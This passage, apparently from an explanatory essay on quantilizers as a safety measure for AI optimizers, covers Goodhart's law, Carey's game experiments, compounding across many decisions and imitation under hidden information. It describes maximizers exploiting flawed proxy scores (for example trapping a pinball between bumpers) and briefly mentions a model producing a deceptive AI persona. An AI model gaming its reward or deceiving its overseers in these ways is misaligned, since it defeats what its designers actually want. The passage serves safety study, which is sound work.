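This explains why the guarantee in the factory was highest at q = 0.6. With no hidden benefits, plan A is worth at most 1, less than the 1.17 that imitation guarantees, so dropping it raises the guarantee to 1.28. Plan B saves 2, more than the new guarantee, so the owner should keep it.

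This advantage disappears if plan A could have a hidden benefit of more than 0.17, because the plan might then be worth more than 1.17, and dropping it would lower the guarantee. The amounts are in thousands of dollars, so in a factory where one plan saves $50,000, a possible hidden benefit of just over $170 is enough to give exact imitation the best guarantee.

The test also covers simpler cases. If every action has the same proxy utility, selection gains nothing and imitation is best. If the human's hidden cost is known to be zero and there are no hidden benefits, the agent can safely take the human's highest-scoring action every time. If k is positive and the human's average proxy utility is finite, a small enough q does worse than imitation in the worst case, because the possible harm grows like 1/q and the proxy utility grows more slowly.

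A guarantee describes the worst case, and the actual outcome may be much better. That depends on whether high-scoring actions are really better or the score merely overrates them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this by writing the proxy score as the true goal plus an error. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They keep only the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold. Lowering a quantilizer's q selects actions in the same way.

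If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps improving the result. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has four times the error's variance, raising an already high threshold raises the average goal by about four fifths of the increase. The remaining fifth is error, so the average hidden cost also rises without limit, but the agent still gains overall.

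Their second example has a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The goal averages 1 and can't fall below zero, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls toward zero. The simplest version of their formulas gives the following averages for a quantilizer.

| q | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
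|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average goal | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Mild selection helps here because the lowest-scoring cases really are poor. Below a q of about 0.38, the quantilizer does worse than the imitator, and by 0.01 it achieves almost none of the goal. The errors in this example are always positive, so the hidden costs are too, and hidden benefits do not contribute to the failure. Taylor's bound gives no useful limit because the human's average error is infinite.

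Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under their assumptions, an agent capable enough to maximize a proxy fully will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But however little information the designer can supply, some proxy will improve on a baseline if the agent pursues it only weakly. This is because slight pressure toward a higher score helps whenever higher-scoring behavior is also somewhat better in fact, and even a proxy with little information can meet that condition.

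The theorem is less encouraging than its name suggests, though. It shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of pressure exist, but gives no method for finding either. Its baseline is also much easier to beat than a competent human would be. It consists of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, which Marklund and colleagues compare to an untrained neural network.

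*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from language models on how often selection improves results in practice. The researchers used a public collection of answers to problems with checkable solutions, with 32 answers to each problem. Thirteen reward models, which are programs trained to score answers, ranked them on five sets of tasks. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the top-scoring eighth with the share among all the answers. The difference is exactly what a 0.125-quantilizer would gain over an imitator of the language models that wrote the answers.

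The quantilizer would have done worse than the imitator in only six combinations, all on the same set of programming problems. Some of these failures were large. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

This is a good record for selection, but each answer was either right or wrong, so no mistake could be far worse than another. Taylor worried about rare actions that do enormous harm, and these would barely change the score on a test that gives every failure a zero.

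Gui and colleagues also explain why heavy-tailed errors need not make selection worse than imitation. If the errors are independent of true quality, and quality has a limit, then scores eventually carry no information about quality as they become more extreme. The agent's performance falls back to the average of the base distribution, so selection has no net effect. Performance can fall below that average only if the errors are related to quality. Even bell-curve errors can cause this if they vary most among the worst answers.

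*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to find a score's rare errors by checking ordinary behavior. In the paper's simplest model, a language model nearly always gives a good answer but occasionally gives one of many bad ones, which the score wrongly rates higher. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are bad, 1,000 different bad answers are possible, and an expert's label corrects the score only for the labeled answer. The paper's theorem then implies that over 180,000 labels on ordinary answers can still leave enough errors for strong optimization to exploit. About 20,000 labels are enough if the designer instead samples from a distribution that favors answers an optimizer might choose. The factory owner should therefore audit the plans a quantilizer would recommend, as well as the adviser's typical ones.

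How an agent is kept near its baseline also matters. Marklund and colleagues penalize *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own choices. This penalty is also common in training language models. The average can be low even when the ratio for one action is very high. Suppose an agent copies a human except that, 1% of the time, it takes an action that the human takes once in a billion decisions. Its density ratio on that action is ten million, but its KL divergence is only about 0.15, compared with 0.69 for a 0.5-quantilizer.

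*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the result as "catastrophic Goodhart". When the proxy is heavy-tailed, some agents have arbitrarily high expected proxy utility no matter how tight the limit on KL divergence is. A limit on Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to high density ratios, prevents this for a broad class of tails. Taylor's cap is the strictest limit of that type because it applies to the highest density ratio. So for a designer who follows Goldilocks' Law and selects mildly, a cap on density ratios is probably safer than a KL penalty, at least if the designer fears rare disasters.

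### Carey's three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which he could measure both the score the agent saw and the performance he wanted. The agents learned from recordings of human play, which he calls trajectories.

| Game | Recordings | Proxy utility | True performance | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Minus 1 for every time step until it finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line |
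| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time spent in play plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games himself, and the Pinball recordings came from a public dataset. For Hopper, the paper lists 1,462 recordings by him and 2,273 by a student volunteer. These add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

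To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy utility, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on those to predict the player's next move. The imitator was the same kind of network trained on all the recordings. The maximizers learned by trial and error to get the highest proxy utility they could, using a different standard algorithm for each game.

The paper is also inconsistent about q. The description of the method gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the graph of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. Carey probably used the values in the graph, since the discussion mentions a result at q = 0.01.

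The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximizers in all three games. The maximizers got high proxy scores by exploiting the flaw in each score, but did badly at what Carey wanted. This result supports Taylor's proposal, although Carey had chosen games whose proxy scores a maximizer could exploit.

Quantilizing did much less well against plain imitation than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a higher q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true for the maximizers, but true for imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01.

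The largest gain came in Hopper, although in theory Pinball should have been the best case. Pinball's only hidden effect is a penalty, so no action has a hidden benefit and Taylor's bound applies. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the score for a way of playing could be too low as well as too high, and Carey set no limit on the error in either direction.

Part of the explanation is that the bound limits how much harm selection can add but doesn't guarantee any improvement. Whether selection helps depends on whether the top-scoring recordings are actually better. In Hopper, people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the 0.01-quantilizer was learning from better players. In Pinball, even the proxy utility showed no clear trend as q fell, so the agents had the drawbacks of selection without the higher scores it was meant to produce.

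There may also have been too little training data. The top 1% is about four of the 380 Pinball games, nine of the Mountain Car recordings, and about 38 of those for Hopper. A network trained on only four games of pinball will often face positions that none of them contained. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems ignore. The agents had only samples from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the top fraction they were meant to learn.

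In Hopper, the agents also departed from the theory in how they chose their moves. The human players could push each joint forward, push it back or leave it alone, but the agents used the average of the pushes their networks predicted instead of picking one at random. If players push forward half the time and back half the time, the average is no push, which those players never chose. Other averages, such as three tenths of a push, weren't available to them. By the definition of density ratio, the theory puts no limit on how harmful such moves could be, for the agent trained on all the recordings as much as for the quantilizers. So the experiments compare learned imitators with learned quantilizers, and Carey's theorem about exact imitation doesn't apply to either.

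Finally, the theorems treat a complete way of playing the game as a single action. Carey selected whole recordings, as the theorems assume, but his networks chose a new move at every time step. A small error in one move could lead to a position that the players had rarely seen, where the next error was likely to be larger.

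## A share-trading program: what happens over many decisions

A program that trades shares once a minute makes hundreds of decisions a day, but Taylor's bound covers only one decision. If the program quantilizes each decision separately, the factor of 1/q can apply again every minute. MIRI listed repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Suppose a trader sits out one minute in ten, at random, and trades in the others. Sitting out earns nothing, so a program with q = 0.9 drops it and trades every minute. Its density ratio on trading is only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in each minute. Now suppose the exchange's software crashes whenever one account trades for a hundred minutes without a break. The program is certain to do this in any given hundred minutes, while the trader's chance is 0.9 to the power 100, or about one in 37,600.

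The probability of a sequence of decisions is the product of the probabilities of each decision, given the ones before it. A quantilizer can raise each of these probabilities by a factor of up to 1/q, so after n decisions its density ratio on the whole sequence can reach (1/q)ⁿ. For 100 decisions, this limit is about 37,600 with q = 0.9 and 10²⁰⁰ with q = 0.01. It stays at 1 however long the program runs only if q = 1.

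A designer could limit the total ratio by raising q as the number of decisions grows. Keeping it to ten over 100 decisions requires a q of at least 0.977. Over a million decisions, the program may drop only about two millionths of the trader's behavior each time, so it imitates the trader almost exactly.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a quantilizer to do something ambitious. Curing cancer presumably takes a long chain of steps, each better than a typical researcher's, and a person would almost never produce the whole chain by luck. A program that picks a top-1% action at every step may well produce it, but its behavior would then be so far from a human's that we could infer very little about the harm from the human's record.

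### Two games, chosen together or separately

The alternative is to rank whole sequences and quantilize once. Taylor compared the two methods in an example with two games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Every number is equally likely under the base distribution, and q is 0.125.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both its numbers are always at least 0.875. A player who follows the base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. If only these pairs do harm, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that player's.

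If the agent ranks pairs by their total score instead, the top eighth consists of all pairs whose scores add up to at least 1.5. The harmful pairs are still among them but make up only an eighth of them. The agent's expected cost is therefore 8 times the human's, the most the one-decision bound allows.

Making each decision separately scores higher only because it departs further from the base distribution. When both methods have the same cap on the density ratio, making the decisions jointly is slightly better.

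| Method | Highest density ratio on a pair | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 1.00 |
| Separately, q = 0.354 | 8 | 1.65 |
| Jointly, q = 0.125 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Separately, q = 0.125 | 64 | 1.875 |
| Jointly, q = 1/64 | 64 | 1.882 |

With two games, the difference is too small to justify much effort. With a hundred games and a total cap of 8, imitation scores 50 on average, separate selection about 51.0 and joint selection about 54.8. Separate selection has to divide a fixed allowance among all the games, so its total gain over imitation never rises much above 1, however many games there are. The gain from joint selection grows roughly with the square root of the number of games.

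So joint selection is the better method where it is possible, but it requires the agent to rank complete courses of action before it starts, including how it would respond to whatever the market does. Each course of action is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, as in Carey's theorems.

Separate selection has another fault when the decisions are linked. Suppose the trader sometimes takes a large loan in the morning and nearly always repays it by noon. Her records make the morning loan look profitable and safe, so the program takes it. At noon the program selects again, and keeping the loan open now ranks higher than repaying it. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) studies this fault in systems that favor steps that would lead to the goal if all later choices followed the base distribution. Better prediction doesn't fix the fault, because the program's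 later choices are also selected and so depart from that distribution. The fault disappears at q = 1, where the program is an exact imitator and its later choices do follow the base distribution.

### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor's other example shows that a sequence of decisions can depart far from human behavior even when each decision is ordinary. A program buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. A second computer records a 0 whenever the program buys and a 1 whenever it sells. After a million minutes, the second computer runs the resulting file as software.

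Suppose the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is suspicious. The trading program's density ratio on each one is 1/0.5 = 2, so someone checking each trade separately would conclude that the program does at most twice the expected harm of a coin-flipper. But a coin-flipper would produce that exact file with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000.

Taylor did not expect quantilizing each trade separately to lead to this. If the program ranks each trade by its own profit, its choices follow the share price, which has nothing to do with the file. The example proves only that a cap on each decision does not rule out the disaster. An agent that ranked trades by their distant effects could stay within the cap and still write the file. An exact imitator of the coin-flipper would have the same negligible chance of writing it as the coin-flipper.

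A pattern of actions can realistically cause harm, even though the file example is far-fetched. Selling a few shares once does nothing to the price, but selling a few every minute for a week may push it far down.

### When harms simply add up

Compounding matters much less if the harm of a sequence is the sum of separate harms from each decision. Suppose the decisions are independent, so that earlier choices don't affect later ones, and let cᵢ ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of decision i. The one-decision bound then holds for any number of decisions.

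1. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs of the individual decisions.
2. Each of these is at most 1/q times the human's, so their sum is at most 1/q times the human's total.

In symbols, E_P[Σcᵢ] = ΣE_P[cᵢ] ≤ (1/q)ΣE_b[cᵢ] = (1/q)E_b[Σcᵢ], where P stands for the agent and b for the human.

If each trade does $1 of damage to other people, then over a hundred minutes the trader does an average of $90 of damage and the program that trades every minute does $100. The ratio is 1/q, or about 1.11. If the damage comes only from a hundred trades in a row, the ratio of expected damage is 37,600. The agent and its base distribution are the same in both cases, so the owner can't tell from the agent's design which ratio applies.

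Taylor warned that assuming additive costs may be dangerous, and asked whether a weaker assumption would allow quantilizing each decision separately but rule out the trades that encode a program. The same proof gives a partial answer. If the total harm is a sum of pieces, each depending on at most k of the independent decisions, the bound is (1/q)ᵏ, regardless of how many decisions there are. With q = 0.9 and k = 5, that is about 1.7. This bound is useful for a harm that depends on five trades in a row, but not for the file, where k is a million.

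### When earlier choices change the situation

An agent's decisions are seldom independent, because each one affects the situations it will face later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy utility put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, so its action probabilities stayed close to the baseline's. But the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

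In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to this kind of problem. Kosoy used a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the world is always in one of several states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy attached the hidden penalty to the states the agent visits, so the expected harm is the average penalty over those visits, with later visits counting for less.

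The proof for one decision also works for many if the share of time spent in each state replaces the probability of each action. If the agent's share of time in every state is at most r times the human's, and penalties are never negative, then its expected penalty is at most r times the human's. The logarithm of the largest ratio of the agent's share to the human's is the *Rényi divergence of infinite order* between the two distributions. Kosoy's agent maximizes its average score minus a fixed multiple of this largest ratio. Maximizing the score under a limit on the ratio is almost equivalent.

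In an invented example, a trader borrows on 10% of days, at random. Borrowing is profitable, so a program that quantilizes each day separately with q = 0.5 borrows on 20% of days. The state is the number of consecutive days, up to today, that the agent has borrowed.

| Days in a row | Trader | Separate quantilizer | Planner with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
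| 2 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The separate quantilizer is in the last state 8 times as often as the trader, although its density ratio on each day's choice is never above 2. The planner instead limits the ratio of its visits to the trader's. It borrows with probability 22.5% after a day without borrowing, and with the trader's own 10% otherwise. Like the separate quantilizer, it borrows on 20% of days overall, so the two make the same amount of money if every day of borrowing earns the same. But the planner's expected penalty is at most twice the trader's, while the separate quantilizer's may be 8 times as large as the trader's.

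Neither figure grows with the length of the run, which is the main gain over the (1/q)ⁿ bound. The policy can also be computed efficiently, at least in theory. Kosoy proved that if the weight on later visits shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the best policy need only depend on the current state, and an algorithm can approximate it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) improved this to an exact solution. Unlike an ordinary maximizer's policy, this one generally has to include some randomness, and it can't be described simply as a draw from the top fraction of actions.

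In return, the agent needs to know all the states, how actions lead from one to another, and how often the human visits each. The penalty must also depend only on the state, not on how the agent reached it. A designer can get around this by including the history in the state, as the table does with days of borrowing. For the share-trading file, though, the state would have to include everything written so far. There would be more than 2 to the power of a million states, the human would almost never visit most of them, and the ratio for the dangerous file would be as enormous as before.

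Visit frequencies seem to be the right thing to limit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a limit on visits can guarantee an agent's true performance, which almost no limit on action probabilities can do in general. They penalize the average density ratio over the agent's visits, which is a looser control than Kosoy's cap on the largest ratio. Their guarantee allows for hidden benefits as well as harms, but the designer must know how closely the proxy tracks the true goal under the baseline policy.

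In the glucose simulator, the baseline policy scored −72.6 on the true goal (in thousands, where higher is better), and optimizing the proxy with no restraint scored −599. The best result with a penalty on action probabilities was −73.4, slightly worse than the baseline. The best result with a penalty on visits was −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true goal. The gap between the two penalties was much smaller in a traffic simulator, where both clearly beat the baseline. How much the choice of penalty matters probably depends on how far small changes in behavior can move the system.

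The visit frequencies have to be estimated. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts visits in sampled runs when the states and actions are discrete, and otherwise trains a neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart. With either method, the estimates are likely to be worst for states that the baseline policy rarely reaches, which matter most for a cap on the largest ratio.

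An older multi-step design does not need this estimate because it ignores human behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have a falsely high reward, and good states are plentiful, the agent loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward.

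They also explain why picking at random among high-scoring policies would not work as well. If a single faulty state gives a huge reward and can be reached in many ways, nearly all the top policies may lead to it. This is a serious problem if every policy counts equally. It is less serious with a human base distribution, because if people reach the faulty state with total probability p across all routes, a quantilizer over whole policies reaches it with probability at most p/q.

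### Counting bits of choice

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a short output. Picking from the top fraction q takes about log₂(1/q) *bits*, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. For q = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. The critics say a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can only choose plans it can describe in that many bits, give or take a constant. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with that approach, so the critics conclude that quantilizers fail too.

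If the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions, a plan that takes n bits to describe has a probability of very roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q around 2⁻ⁿ will therefore choose that plan or something that scores at least as well. Conversely, in a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, one of the first 2ⁿ or so is probably in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a maximizer needs only about n bits to give its number.

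Density ratios multiply over separate decisions, so their logarithms, measured in bits, add. At q = 0.9, each decision supplies 0.15 bits, but a hundred supply 15.2, which allows a combined density ratio of about 37,600. A million trades at q = 0.5 supply a million bits, enough to write the whole file. Imitation, where q = 1, supplies log₂(1) = 0 bits per decision, so its total stays at zero however many trades it makes. The imitator's trades may contain plenty of information, but none of it comes from selection by the score.

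It is weaker as an objection because it assumes a base distribution unlike any person's. People do not favor plans just because they are short. Suppose a ruinous plan takes ten bits to describe. A base distribution that favors short plans gives it a probability of about one in a thousand, so a 0.001-quantilizer might choose it every time. If the base distribution is instead a human trader who would choose the plan once in a billion decisions, the same quantilizer would choose it at most once in a million decisions on average. A maximizer limited to ten-bit plans could still choose it.

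The converse half of the argument still holds, since the numbered list could consist of samples from the trader's behavior. But a maximizer that can only choose from such a list is doing best-of-n selection, so the best-of-n bound limits its expected harm.

### What exact imitation needs over time

An imitator avoids compounding only if it matches the human's probabilities given the whole history so far, not just on average. Suppose another trader also borrows on 10% of days, but never on two days in a row. A program that borrows on a random 10% of days has the same average, but on about one day in a thousand it will have borrowed three days in a row. If a third loan in a row bankrupts the fund, the trader's expected harm from this is zero, so no multiple of it can bound the program's.

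The average would be good enough if each loan did the same damage regardless of the others, because the costs would simply add up. For harms that lie in a pattern, each factor in the product has to equal the trader's: the probability of this decision, after everything that came before it. Then every sequence is exactly as likely as it would be with her. (A learned imitator gets these factors slightly wrong, and its errors can accumulate.)

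The imitator therefore has to remember as far back as the trader does. If she stops borrowing for a month after a warning from her bank, a program whose input covers only the past week will start borrowing again too soon, no matter how many years of her records it learned from.

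## A predictable adviser and a driver who sees more: what counts as the human's distribution

The more information a program has about the person it copies, the better it can predict her, and very good prediction is a problem for a quantilizer. The factory adviser recommends plan A on 40% of mornings, plan B on 30%, and so on down to plan E on 1%. On any particular morning, though, her choice may involve very little chance. A program with information about how she had slept, what she had read at breakfast and which supplier had just phoned might predict plan B with near certainty.

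### When the base distribution collapses

Suppose the program gives plan B a probability of 1. Then the best half of the distribution is all plan B, and so is the best hundredth. The quantilizer therefore imitates the adviser exactly, whatever q is. Taylor's bound still holds, but lowering q no longer increases the savings.

A nearly certain prediction of the adviser's choice can lead to worse recommendations than a certain one. If the program gives plan B 99.9% and plan E 0.1%, a 0.01-quantilizer recommends plan E 10% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer recommends it every time. That is within the bound if the adviser really had a one-in-a-thousand chance of recommending plan E that morning. If she had no chance of recommending it, the 0.1% is an error in the program, and lowering q makes a recommendation based on that error more likely.

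Current models are far from predicting individuals with certainty. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) discusses *digital twins*, language models that predict one person's answers from a long record of that person's earlier ones. One set of twins, built from more than 500 answers by each of 2,058 Americans, averaged 71.7% accuracy. That was about 87.7% of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice, which implies that they were consistent about 82% of the time. So some of the variation in a person's answers would probably remain unexplained even if a program had every answer she ever gave. A program that also knew her mood on the day might explain more of it.

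People suggested several repairs in online discussions of the problem in 2019. One is that the adviser could deliberately act at random, but it isn't clear how she should do that. If she rolls a die to choose from a list, the base distribution depends only on the list and the die, so the habits and scruples that made her worth copying affect it only through what she leaves off the list.

A more promising idea is to predict her choice many times, from slightly different starting points, and use the spread of predictions as the base distribution. The program might predict what she would choose if the plans on her list were in a different order, if she felt a little colder or more irritable, or if she had just read some random words. The reasoning is that people pass over many plans only because something else came to mind, without judging them to be bad.

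The person who suggested the idea admitted that changes like these can go wrong. If the program imagines a warmer room, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket will decide worse, because the decision should depend on the temperature. Changing the adviser's mood causes the same problem when the mood is a response to something real, such as alarm at a plan. Changing the order of the list has no effect on an adviser who reads all of it carefully, so her distribution stays collapsed. A careless adviser's choices do spread out, but the spread only reflects her carelessness. Most random words are harmless, but a few may make her think of the river.

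Whichever of these the program varies, the bound now compares the agent with a hypothetical adviser. Suppose the real adviser is certain this morning to recommend plan B, which causes no harm, but 1% of the random words would lead her to recommend plan E, which causes a harm of 100. The varied distribution then has an expected harm of 1, and a 0.01-quantilizer recommends plan E every time. The resulting harm of 100 is within the bound for the varied distribution, even though the real adviser would have caused none.

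Another suggestion is to use a distribution that isn't based on humans and gives an action more probability the less it would change what the agent can achieve later. This would remove the need for a model of people, but there would also be no human record of harm to start from.

### One person or many

A designer could also get a spread by copying many people at once. Language models do this to some extent whether or not the designer wants it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often stay close to how people in general answer, even when asked to answer as one particular person. Wang and colleagues also found that digital twins can reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differs from the average.

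A distribution drawn from a population includes the advice of the population's most reckless members. Suppose a hundred factory advisers give advice equally often. Ninety-nine recommend light bulbs nine times in ten and new machinery otherwise. The light bulbs save 1, the machinery saves 5, and neither does any harm. The hundredth adviser always recommends dumping waste in the river, which saves 50 and causes 100 in damage.

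| Base distribution | q | Chance of dumping | Average saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful adviser | 1 | 0% | 1.4 | 0 |
| One careful adviser | 0.1 | 0% | 5.0 | 0 |
| All hundred | 1 | 1% | 1.9 | 1 |
| All hundred | 0.1 | 10% | 9.5 | 10 |
| All hundred | 0.01 | 100% | 50.0 | 100 |

The reckless adviser makes 1% of the group's recommendations, but all of the 0.01-quantilizer's recommendations come from him because his only idea scores highest. The group's harm in the table is therefore as high as the bound allows.

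The owner can avoid this by picking an adviser at random and quantilizing that adviser's distribution alone. At q = 0.1, this saves 5.45 on average, and the chance of dumping stays at 1%. Selection then affects which of that adviser's ideas the owner hears, but not who gives the advice. But the method requires a program that can tell advisers apart, and the digital twins were weak at this.

Even an imitator of the whole group needs to keep track of whom it is copying. An owner who hires one of the hundred advisers at random and keeps him for a hundred days has a 1% chance of ever hearing a recommendation to dump waste. If a program instead draws an adviser at random each day, the chance is 63%. The expected number of such recommendations is one in both cases, so the two are equally harmful if the damage from each dumping adds up, but the daily draw is much worse if the first dumping kills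 the river.

Ranking people by their results rather than by how good their plans look in advance gives reckless people a further advantage. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model by the organization theorist James March in which many firms compete for the best result. The more firms compete, the more likely the winner is to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. Suppose 99 careful traders earn 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a reckless one earns 3 on average with a standard deviation of 5. If the results follow bell curves, the reckless trader comes first about 18% of the time.

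*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) uses a model to show that when early luck makes later success more likely, the very top performers can be less able on average than the people just below them. Liu and Tsay illustrate this with American pop charts from 1980 to 2008, where acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had better prospects for their next single than acts with a top-20 hit. A quantilizer that learns from the highest-scoring recordings, as Carey's did, could have the same problem.

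With a language model, the population also includes people who don't exist. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that asks for an extremely capable person. The model might write as a biologist whose very useful invention also makes an engineered pandemic more likely. Harder selection may turn up a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. A commenter on the post thought an unsafe training distribution mattered more than the harm selection adds, which seems right for any population nobody has vetted.

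### A driver who sees the light

An imitator can also do harm because it knows less than the human about the situation. Suppose a traffic light is red half the time, and a driver brakes exactly when it is red. An imitator that can't see the light brakes at random half the time, so it runs a red light a quarter of the time, while the driver never does. This happens even though the imitator's density ratio is 1 for both braking and driving on, which should make its expected harm equal to the driver's.

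To restore the bound, the agent's probabilities have to match the human's in each situation, not just overall. The same is true for the adviser who recommends dumping waste only when the river is dry. Let x be the full situation, including everything the human's choice depended on, and let P(a|x) and b(a|x) be the agent's and the human's probabilities of taking action a in that situation. The requirement is P(a|x) ≤ b(a|x)/q for every a and x. The original proof then works within each situation, and averaging over situations gives the bound, provided that the agent and the human meet each situation equally often. The blind imitator fails this test on red, where the driver's probability of driving on is 0 and the imitator's is 50%.

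This requirement makes the predictable adviser harder to repair. An easy way to widen a collapsed distribution is to leave facts out of the predictor's input. Leaving out the color of the light turns a certain prediction into an even split between stopping and driving on. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks these two actions by speed then always drives on, including the half of the time when the light is red. If the input includes the color, the same quantilizer stops on red because the driver always does, but it also gains nothing over imitation. Quantilizing is useful only where some of the human's behavior remains unpredictable even given every fact relevant to the harm.

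Researchers on *imitation learning*, which trains programs on demonstrations, have studied demonstrators who see more than the learner. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) discusses drone recordings of highway traffic. The recordings show each car's position and speed but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also uses. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the demonstrator always scores 1, while an imitator that perfectly matches the demonstrator's behavior, given everything the drone recorded, scores 0.5. More recordings would not help, because none would show the tail light.

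Missing information doesn't always make an imitator do worse. If the driver chose between two equally safe lanes according to the song on the radio, an imitator that couldn't hear the radio could choose at random and do no extra harm. Zhang and colleagues prove an exact condition for when an imitator can count on matching the demonstrator's results, given a diagram of what influences what. Roughly, nothing the imitator can't see may affect both the choice and the outcome, once the imitator has taken account of what it can see. The song meets this condition because it affects only the choice, and so does a patch of ice that neither the driver nor the imitator can see, because it affects only the outcome. The traffic light affects both, so an imitator that can't see it can't count on matching the driver's results.

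An imitator can sometimes work out what the human saw. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 thesis, uses the history of a situation to infer hidden factors that the expert could observe. For example, a self-driving car that can't detect the traffic light might infer that it is red from the cars ahead slowing down.

However, the human's record may contain no examples of gathering missing information. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) describes a maze in which the teacher sees all the neighboring squares and the student sees only the three in front of it. The student needs to turn around to look for obstacles, but it can't learn this by copying the teacher, which never needs to. Similarly, a driver who can see the light never demonstrates what to do when it is out of view.

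Extra information can mislead an imitator too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the two occur together in the recordings, a program may learn to brake when the light is on. When the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it may never brake.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested a related problem on simulated robots in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. In one task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in wind that also disturbed its compass. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the imitators had only the compass. Standard methods learned to turn according to the compass and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. The two new methods ignored such misleading readings and, across all the tasks, reached about 90% of the expert's success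 rate on average. That is a large improvement, but the designers had to know which readings to ignore, and a high success rate doesn't limit how bad the failures are.

The other remedy is to limit the demonstrator to what the imitator can see. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues tried this in *LEAD* (2025), using a driving simulator whose expert was a program with access to the simulator's exact data. They made the expert ignore pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and slow down at night and in heavy rain. On routes about two kilometers long, the student's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The expert's own score stayed at 73 despite these restrictions, still far above the student's.

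Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether this would work with human demonstrators. A factory owner could try it by showing the adviser only the screen that the program gets. The adviser might do more harm than before, because she would have less information. But her record would show how a careful person acts when she knows she can't see everything, and the bound would compare two decision-makers with the same view.

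*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, sets the less demanding goal of performing at least as well as the expert. For safety this may be enough. A car that can't see the light could avoid running red lights by stopping every time, although its density ratio on braking would be 2 and it would make no progress. Still, the example shows that when the human has private information, copying her frequencies exactly can do more harm than departing from them.

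### Estimating the human's harm rate

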